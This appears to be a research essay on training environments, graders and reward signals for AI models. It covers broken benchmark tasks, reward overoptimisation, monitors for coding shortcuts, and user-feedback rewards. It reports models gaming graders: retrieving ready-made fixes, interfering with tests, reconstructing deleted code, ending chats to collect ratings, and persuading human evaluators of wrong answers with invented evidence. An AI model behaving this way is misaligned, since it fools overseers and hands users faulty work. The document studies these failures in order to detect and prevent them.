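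To remove such tasks, the team built an AI judge that explores the code and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared the judge with human labels using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. Across five versions, the judge scored 91–95% on clarity but only 75–81% on whether the tests matched, because it had to work out what the tests covered. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on two coding benchmarks and about the same on a third.

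Careful human work doesn't solve the problem either. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, one of the two benchmarks on which filtering helped, also takes its tasks from past code changes. Professional engineers built the environments, experts wrote a problem statement and requirements for each task, and people checked the tests. Even so, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

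OpenAI first used an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI investigators judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, while others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share that isn't broken. So at least 8% of all tasks must be both broken and "solved" by the lower count of broken tasks, and at least 14% by the higher one. In some of these, weak tests probably let poor work through. In others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or remembered the original fix. Training on such tasks would reward poor work, guessing and memorization.

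OpenAI says AI agents now make these flaws much easier to find. But the agents were worst at finding weak test coverage, the flaw that matters most for edge cases. The engineers chose it more often than any other problem, for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a very similar problem for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

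They give several reasons for the gaps, most of which apply to training environments:

- People can't think of every circumstance. The builder of the customer database never imagines a duplicate record.
- Thinking of more circumstances and writing them down costs too much. The builder knows about duplicates but has no time to add them.
- Nobody can verify some things at reasonable cost. A program can't easily check whether a message to a client was tactful.
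- The parties expect to revise the terms once they know more. The builder plans to improve the grader after the first training run.

More money would help with drafting and perhaps verification, but it's less clear that it would help people imagine what they have overlooked.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't cover vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. They conjecture that a robust solution will require AI systems to consult outside norms as people do, because no designer can write all those norms into the reward.

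Language models developed since 2018 have been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people expect of one another, so a current model would probably identify breaking the vase as a mistake. Training can still reinforce breaking it if the quickest attempts do so and the grader counts only boxes.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the same effect in people. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. An employer can therefore do better by weakening or even dropping the incentive for the measurable part of a job. This suggests that a coding environment that rewards only passed tests could make the code worse in ways that tests don't detect.

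### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose that real use of an office assistant contains 1,000 types of trap, such as a duplicate record or an outdated contact, and that each type appears in 1 of every 10,000 interactions. Individually they are rare, but together they affect 10% of the traffic. A builder now draws 2,000 training tasks at random from real use. The probability that a given type appears in none of them is

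(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.819

On average, then, the tasks miss about 819 of the 1,000 types. Those types make up 819/10,000 of real traffic, or about 8%. Adding tasks helps slowly:

| Tasks sampled | Types missed | Share of real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 819 | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 368 | 3.7% |
| 30,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 46,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the builder draws each task independently and from the same mix of situations as real use. It also assumes that no interaction contains two traps, though allowing overlaps lowers the 8.2% only to 7.9%.

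It is generous to assume that the tasks are independent. If the builder writes ten variations on each of 200 scenarios, and the variations share the same traps, the 2,000 tasks would cover no more types than 200 independent tasks and would miss about 980.

But experts don't choose tasks at random. A tax adviser who remembers twenty awkward cases can put all twenty into an environment, however rare they are. A builder with a complete list of the 1,000 types could cover them all with 1,000 tasks, but making that list is difficult.

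A random sample of real traffic can be used to estimate roughly how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of types that appear exactly once by the sample size. In this example, about 164 types would appear once in a sample of 2,000, which again gives 8.2%. But someone has to recognise a trap when it appears, and builders who invent their tasks have no such sample.

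The 8% can include interactions that a model handles correctly even though nothing like them was in its training. If it handles nine out of ten unfamiliar types, it fails in about 0.8% of interactions. That is still around 8,000 failures a day for an assistant handling a million requests a day.

### Passing tests and acceptable work

Researchers can check whether people accept the work that automatic graders pass, though nobody can count the traps that builders have missed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) ran this check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real code changes graded by tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches were written by humans.

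The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore rescaled the results so that the human patches scored 100%. The AI agents then scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Some of those patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which tests aren't designed to check. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had also missed real faults. The maintainers couldn't run automatic checks of their own, but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the agents.

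METR doesn't consider the gap a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used larger changes and found a wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge.

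Code can also need fixing after a maintainer approves it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work, though part of the difference may come from the two groups doing different tasks. Of the confirmed fixes to the agents' work, 69.6% came from the same agent that made the original pull request.

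Builders can close some of this gap by asking maintainers to write down their standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The maintainers used tests and rubrics to define what they would merge, including style and whether a change stays within scope. The resulting graders had an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro.

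Each task took over 40 hours, and together they took more than 6,000. At that rate, the 2,000 tasks in the calculation above would take 80,000 hours. Still, the exercise shows that maintainers can explain much of what they leave unstated when they take the time.

Models do not yet meet these standards. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which has larger and more varied tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition reports from its experience with Devin that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

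### Problems the client doesn't mention

In professional advice, the most valuable work is often meeting a requirement the client didn't state. The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of benchmarks for professional work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates satisfy that rule.

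But Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a long delay in the sale could be very expensive. OpenAI's Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. A grader that checked only the answer to Anna's question would have given both models full marks.

The benchmark also shows that environments can be messy. Its 50 assignments contain 1,789 files, including a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, a company that services silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its crews' job log covers five states. Nobody tells the agent to check the assumption against the log.

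Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%. A pass requires meeting at least 95% of a task's criteria, so models could be doing most of the work correctly and still fail most tasks. For example, a model that met each of 40 criteria 88% of the time, independently, would pass only about 13% of the time. Even so, the missing part could be something important to a client, such as a deadline.

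DAYJOB is better evidence about models than about the limits of training environments. Tax experts wrote the assignments and criteria, and other experts reviewed them, so the benchmark contains only traps that these experts foresaw and can't show how many they overlooked.

### Can builders find the missing cases?

Software makers are an obvious source of help. Barber and Denain argue that companies such as Salesforce and Slack know their products' edge cases better than anyone. They describe a wave of partnerships between AI developers and product companies, and think many of these probably involve building environments or tasks. But not every company wants to help. Amazon, for example, has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

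For *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, Snowflake, which makes data software, turned 65 of its merged code changes into tasks. Agents passed 80% of trials when a change involved only Java but 55% when it spanned Java and C++. A benchmark drawn only from Python projects, such as SWE-bench, wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

An outside builder might never have invented these real cases, but Snowflake's engineers had already dealt with each one and written tests for it. Because scripts do nearly all of the construction, Snowflake can keep adding tasks as its engineers merge new changes. The method therefore adds new cases only after people discover them, at least as long as people are the ones who run into them.

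Tasks can also be generated automatically. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 hand-built environments, each of which can generate an unlimited number of problems. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers. Once it solves at least 90% of the hardest current problems, the environment starts generating longer lists. This keeps the problems hard enough for the model to learn from, but the longer lists are only harder versions of a known problem.

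Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better on the unfamiliar environments as the number of training environments grew. A single environment could already supply endless problems, so the improvement must have come from the greater variety of problems rather than the extra data.

Training a small model on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points. Continuing its previous training instead raised the average by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing power.

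This is good evidence that models can transfer what they learn to new kinds of problem. However, the 50 test environments, which the model had not seen, were chosen at random from the same 400. They contained only problems that the people who built them had already thought of and whose answers a program could check.

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoEnv, a system in which a model writes its own training environments, starting from ten examples. The model proposes new environments as Python programs, and automatic checks reject those that don't run, give inconsistent answers or closely resemble earlier ones. The model also reviews each program three times, and a single objection keeps it out of training.

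In 100 training steps, one model produced 840 accepted environments. Training this way raised the average score of a different model, already strong at reasoning, from 72.4 to 74.8 on eight tests, while training on Zeng and colleagues' hand-built environments lowered it to 69.2. The gains extended beyond puzzles. The model's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose from 65.2% to 70.2%, although that comparison rests on a single run.

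EvoEnv is unlikely to produce environments that contain the traps of office work, for two reasons. It rewards environments for differing from earlier ones but not for resembling anything users do. The model also drifted towards problems that are easy to write and check, and 68% of its environments involved number theory. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish the same benefits for open-ended judgement or interactive tool use.

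The system also accepts an environment only if the model solves some, but not all, of the sample problems. Rejecting an environment where the model fails every problem is sensible, because the environment may be broken. But this also removes sound environments that the model can't yet handle at all, and these may include some of the most important edge cases.

Human builders also can't easily tell whether a task that a model never solves is hard or faulty. The Qwen Team found far more faulty tasks among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested having another person attempt such a task without seeing the answer. If that person succeeds, the task is at least possible.

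Zeng and colleagues also tried having leading models write environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without people. The instructions were ambiguous, the problem generators were unreliable, or the graders failed on unexpected answers. EvoEnv's results suggest that automatic checks can do much of this quality control for short mathematical programs. Simulated workplaces such as OfficeTown add artificial colleagues, which fills one obvious gap. But those colleagues can expose the model being trained only to surprises that their designers or underlying models can produce.

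More variants of known cases could still be enough if they teach habits that carry over to unknown ones. Suppose the 1,000 types of trap fall into 50 families of 20, and meeting any member of a family prepares the model for the rest. Each family then appears in 20 of every 10,000 interactions, and the probability that 2,000 random tasks miss it entirely is

(1 − 20/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.018

The tasks would miss about one family out of 50, or roughly 0.2% of real traffic instead of 8%. How much the missing cases matter therefore depends heavily on how much they have in common. A model might learn from either duplicate records or outdated contacts to check before it overwrites anything. To handle Anna's deadline, it needs the habit of warning clients about things they didn't ask about, but it also needs to know a particular tax rule.

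Such habits may also be inconsistent. Opus caught Anna's deadline every time, but in another DAYJOB assignment it told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its retirement advice on that unverified assumption.

Builders could measure this kind of transfer by leaving whole families of professional traps out of training and testing the model on them, much as Zeng and colleagues did with puzzles. But the test could include only families that somebody had already thought of.

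## What happens when a model learns to exploit its grader

A model can also fail in situations that its training covered well, because it has learned to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted. This can develop later in training even if the grader worked well at the start. Reinforcement learning favours the attempts that score highest, and an attempt can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it.

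Suppose a grader's score for a sales report is the report's true quality plus a random error. If both follow a bell curve, a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use gives the share of a score difference that is real:

real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the error)

Early in training, the reports range from hopeless to good. If quality has a variance of 9 and the grader's error has a variance of 1, then 90% of a difference in score reflects quality. Later, every report has correct figures and a sensible layout, and the variance of quality might be only 0.25. The grader is as accurate as before, but only 20% of a difference in score now reflects quality. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so a one-point difference counts almost three times as much as it did early on.

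Random errors like these only slow progress. Quality falls when the grader makes consistent mistakes, and those mistakes can grow during training. A slight preference for long comments does little harm while every comment is one to three sentences long. Once training has stretched the comments to two pages, the grader is scoring comments unlike any its developers tested it on.

### The overoptimisation curve

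Gao's team at OpenAI measured how far quality falls. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model from the InstructGPT project stood in for people. The team used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, and then optimised language models against those. The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which the paper calls the gold reward, rose at first, then peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

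gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A higher α means that training helps more at first, and a higher β means that the grader's flaws catch up sooner. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

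| Distance from the starting model (d) | Gold reward (0 = before training) |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10.0 | −1.51 |

At d = 7.4 the model is no better than before training, although its measured reward has risen throughout.

Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. Surprisingly, a model five times as large did not exploit the grader more, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

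The gold reward follows a similar curve, d × (α − β × d), when developers do no training but sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, found that selecting the honest attempts that an AI judge scored highest on programming problems opened a large gap between the judge's scores and the results of running the code. When they instructed a language model to fool the judge, it failed to raise the scores. A grader's scores can therefore become unreliable under optimisation even if nothing is trying to deceive it.

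Later work extended the curve in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a given amount of preference data can achieve:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(min(log M, K))

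M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model again stood in for people. It implies that when K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. More data of the same kind also helps very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 41%, and doubling the limit would take a trillion comparisons.

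This result counts against buying one very large set of human preferences and training on it indefinitely. But the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Labels on the answers that the grader currently ranks highest can be much more useful. In a small programming test, Reddy and Karmakar found them about ten times as efficient as labels on random answers.

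### Three requirements for a grader

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's paper on training coding agents, sets out three requirements for a grader. It should be scalable, meaning practical to run on the number of rollouts in training. It should be faithful, so that the score reflects what the user wants and not a narrow substitute. It should also be robust, meaning it stays accurate on unusual attempts and as the model keeps improving. The team judges that each common grader falls short on one of these requirements.

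| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover only a thin layer of what users want | Relatively |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Human expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" for the faithfulness of AI judges is generous outside programming, given how close to chance untrained judges came on creative writing.

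Having experts review every attempt would be too expensive. Each training step of *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. At the $86 per review that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for professional work, experts would cost about $2.2 million per step. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the entire reinforcement learning run for its larger model, and automatic grading accounted for 12.7% of that.

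### Shortcuts in programming tasks

The Qwen Team tested how far a monitor could make up for the weaknesses of unit tests. Even when the tests match the instructions, they check only the final code, so they don't show whether a model repaired a bug or took a shortcut. The shortcuts included finding an existing solution, interfering with the tests, and writing code that works only for the visible test cases.

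After the team removed known leaks from the environments, most shortcuts no longer helped the model pass. Attempts that interfered with the tests or the grading program passed less often than average. But the model retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% overall. Reinforcement learning will tend to make this behavior more common because it is rewarded more often.

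The monitor therefore examined the whole attempt: the commands, network access, files opened and edited, and final code. When it found a pattern on a list of suspicious behaviours, the system reduced the reward. An AI reviewer periodically read a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The system then added any recurring new shortcut to the list.

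The figures below are averages over three public programming benchmarks. The third row adds the first two.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Used a flagged shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

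The monitored model's test pass rate was almost eight points lower, so a developer who looked only at that number would have chosen the unmonitored model. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean solutions fell sharply towards the end.

The same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts in training and to identify clean solutions afterwards, so a shortcut it missed would count as a success. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works once a model trains against it. The 20-point rise in clean solutions may also overstate the gain in skill, because the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of the problems without taking a shortcut. Still, the fall in flagged shortcuts is too large to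 dismiss, and regularly updating the list makes it harder for one undiscovered trick to spread.

### Judging a web page by using it

Tests are even less adequate for web pages, because a page can run without errors and still look bad or have a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen Team first built AI judges that read the code, looked at screenshots and worked through a checklist averaging 26 items. These judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons between pages, though ties may account for some of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning depends on those individual comparisons, so a judge that ranks models well may still give poor rewards.

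Models trained with such judges learned to pad their pages with more and more styling and program code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judging system that uses the page. One model plans a series of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and an AI judge scores the recording against the checklist.

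Training with this judge improved scores on test tasks, and page length stayed stable. The judge still receives the source code, but the paper attributes the improvement to basing the reward on what the page does. Extra styling code doesn't help a page meet a checklist item that requires the menu to open.

The team also used the interactive judge to select the best of four attempts for further training, which raised a model's score from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark graded by people. The gain is encouraging, but this test didn't compare the interactive judge with the earlier ones. Using the page made the judge better at checking function, but the Qwen Team acknowledges that its judges still struggle with things people notice at a glance, such as whether an animation feels natural or a design looks polished.

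### Does every grader have to keep changing?

The Qwen Team concludes from these experiments that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a model improves, so developers must keep improving the grader alongside it. The model may find ways to exploit a fixed grader, or it may become so good that every attempt gets the same score and there is nothing left to learn.

The claim is too strong for tasks with a complete automatic check. In Reddy and Karmakar's small programming test, a grader that ran each program and compared its results with the right answers kept selecting better programs as the number of candidates grew to 2,048. A grader that had learned to judge programs by their surface features did best at around 512 candidates and then got worse. In a larger version of the test, the learned grader's selections levelled off instead of declining. Developers can keep a complete check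 unchanged while supplying harder problems, as they already do in mathematics.

The evidence on incomplete graders supports the Qwen Team. Reddy and Karmakar also trained a model with GRPO against a reward model that they never updated. The model's reward rose while its score from running the code fell by 90%. In a second run, they regularly retrained the reward model on a stream of real results amounting to 10%, and the score from running the code ended up six times as high. Retraining it on an AI judge's verdicts with the same budget worked less well. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a grader needs new information from outside the training loop, and that another model's verdicts are a worse source than real results.

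Several recent methods nevertheless update graders without fresh human labels. *CARE* (2026) notes that the standard remedy in RLHF, regularly collecting new human feedback, is slow and expensive. It instead rewrites rubrics during training when it detects that the model is exploiting them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training the model and training its rubric generator. It switches to the generator when the rewards stop distinguishing between attempts, and back to the model when the rubrics stop improving.

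Changing the grader makes progress harder to measure. A model that scores 0.7 under a rubric in March and 0.6 under a stricter one in April may have improved. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore argues that developers need to track grader versions when the grader and the model evolve together.

### Who finds the exploits

By 2026, AI was doing much of the work of finding flaws in graders. Before training on a programming task, Xiaomi has an AI agent attempt it four times. A second agent works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt and flags any disagreement with the tests. A "hack agent" then searches the environments for ways to get the reward without doing the work. It started with examples of exploits from the company's early experiments but found many that the team hadn't seen. The team kept fixing the exploits and rerunning the agent until it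 found no more.

Xiaomi also audits attempts throughout training, because a more capable model may find exploits that the hack agent missed. When an AI grader confirms that an attempt exploited the environment, Xiaomi sets its reward to zero. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts. With 25,000 attempts per step, that could still be several hundred, not counting any the grader missed.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) that its model found increasingly sophisticated workarounds as it improved. For example, the model reconstructed deleted code from files left behind in the environment. Cursor found and diagnosed these problems with AI monitoring tools. The company also trains on feedback from real users, and *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that each attempted exploit in this training "essentially becomes a bug report".

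Automation makes sense because rare exploits are hard to find by hand. If 2% of rollouts use a particular exploit, someone who reads 150 random transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing it. If only 0.1% use it, they would have to read about 3,000 transcripts for the same chance, but in a run the size of Xiaomi's, around 25 rollouts per step would be earning rewards that way. *HACKTRACE* (2026) presents a detector that takes little enough compute to run throughout training and looks for attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed.

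People still contribute in at least two ways. The first is deciding what counts as cheating. In ordinary software work, checking whether somebody has already published a fix is good practice. Xiaomi and the Qwen Team treat it as an exploit because the tasks are supposed to teach a model to repair code itself. An AI reviewer can recognise the behaviour in thousands of transcripts, but the developers have to decide whether they want it. That decision is part of specifying the task, and making it once can cover an entire training run.

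People also check AI judges and monitors for mistakes. Wong and colleagues used a language model to look for features of responses that were associated with their AI judge's mistakes. They added two features based on their own initial observations, the share of prose in a response and the share of comments in the code. HackBench, a test in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measures how well AI monitors find exploits in long transcripts by comparing their verdicts with audited labels for individual commands. Without a trusted reference like this, a developer can't tell whether a monitor reports few exploits because there are few or because it misses them.

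The published accounts describe AI agents doing most of the searching, while the companies' own staff apparently decide what to fix. It's hard to say how many hours of human work remain, but it is far less work than scoring every rollout. The work needs engineers who understand the environment more than it needs large numbers of raters.

### People can be misled too

Human review is a useful check on automatic graders only if people are harder to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text, and gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to check a program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

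The trained models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. They also accepted far more wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
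| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first case, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the evaluators wrote.

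However, the training setup had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained with it had much chance of learning which answers were right, but the reward model could still favour arguments that sounded convincing.

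Chandna and colleagues then reran the second of the three experiments with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. Changes other than restoring the passages also contributed. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

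Wen's team stood by its claim in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The team argued that many companies shorten texts in this way, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read it.

The replication greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But Wen's evaluators did accept many more wrong answers, so the experiment is still good evidence of what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the work. That situation also arises outside flawed experiments, for instance when a client rates tax advice without knowing the tax rules. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already materialised in products trained on user feedback. GPT-4o's sycophantic update in 2025 is probably the best-known example.

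The Qwen Team's description of expert review as robust therefore holds only if experts have enough time and information. Wen's evaluators had three or ten minutes per answer, whereas the GDPval experts took almost two hours per deliverable.

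## Feedback from users and real outcomes

People who use a model for their own work have good reason to check its output carefully, because mistakes will affect their work. They also do it for free. A developer who can turn their reactions into rewards gets judgements on real tasks, including many that no builder of environments would have thought of. But these reactions can be hard to interpret.

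| Signal | Example | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | The accountant clicks thumbs-up | Within minutes | Few people rate, and a pleasant tone helps |
| Accepted or rejected edit | The accountant keeps a suggested formula | Within seconds | It also depends on how the software shows the suggestion |
| Correction in conversation | "You left out the refunds" | Within minutes or hours | The user may be wrong or unclear |
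| Later outcome | The auditors find no errors | Months later | Many other things affect it |

### Ratings and accepted edits

Meta built a reward model that predicts whether a user of its chatbot will give a reply a heart emoji (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It trained versions of the chatbot on this reward combined with others for helpfulness and safety, then tested them on live users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

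But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it started saying goodbye too often. Users tend to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. A version with a third of the weight on hearts gained 9.7% more hearts and lost only 4% in helpfulness.

Accepted edits are far more plentiful. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

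0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to suggest nothing when it would probably be wrong. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. The training seems to have helped mostly by removing unwanted suggestions rather than by improving the code Tab writes.

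In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect users' reactions, update the model, check it for regressions and release it in about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of a programmer's working environment to simulate, and training on real users removes the need to simulate them.

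Composer also learned ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Millions of user reactions hadn't established how many questions a good assistant should ask, and Cursor's staff changed the reward after noticing this behavior in their monitoring.

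Developers even have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a plug-in that records a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds. It would therefore record a good suggestion as rejected if a programmer took eleven seconds to read it.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that gets its reward from an AI judge rather than from users' reactions, which instead help decide which version to release. Internal testers found that an early version often put the right code a line or more away from where it belonged, a problem that did not show up in automatic benchmarks or experiments on users. Users also dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing ignored ones again, even though the model had not changed. A developer who compares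 reactions to different versions of a product could therefore easily credit the model for an improvement in the interface.

### How one correction becomes a training example

A correction is more informative than a rejection because it includes an answer the user prefers. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes how Tencent uses corrections to train a code-completion model. For example, a programmer calculating net revenue might change the model's suggestion from the sum of all sales to sales minus refunds.

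1. When the model makes its suggestion, the system saves the code before and after the cursor. These two blocks mark the edges of a gap.
2. The programmer edits the suggestion while the system keeps track of the gap.
3. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the code at the edges, the system takes whatever is now in the gap as the final answer.
4. This may include several later lines, so a language model cuts it down to the part the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion.
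5. An automatic check discards examples with faulty code, passwords or personal data. It also discards those where it's unclear whether the model should have suggested anything.
6. Training makes the model more likely to write "sales minus refunds" when it sees the saved code.

The programmer only has to finish the job. The last step is imitation, not reinforcement learning, because the system already has the target text and doesn't need to score attempts.

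Tencent used 50,000 such examples to raise the acceptance rate among its own developers from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The rate also rose among outside users, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of one company. But the share of Tencent developers' code that the model wrote rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. As with Cursor Tab, part of the increase in acceptance may come from the model making fewer or safer suggestions.

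### The Qwen study of user feedback

In longer tasks, users usually make corrections in words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied chatbot conversations and distinguished users who rephrase a request, say that an answer is wrong, explain how to fix it, or ask for something missing. In long conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers to address users' complaints. Training on the rewritten answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

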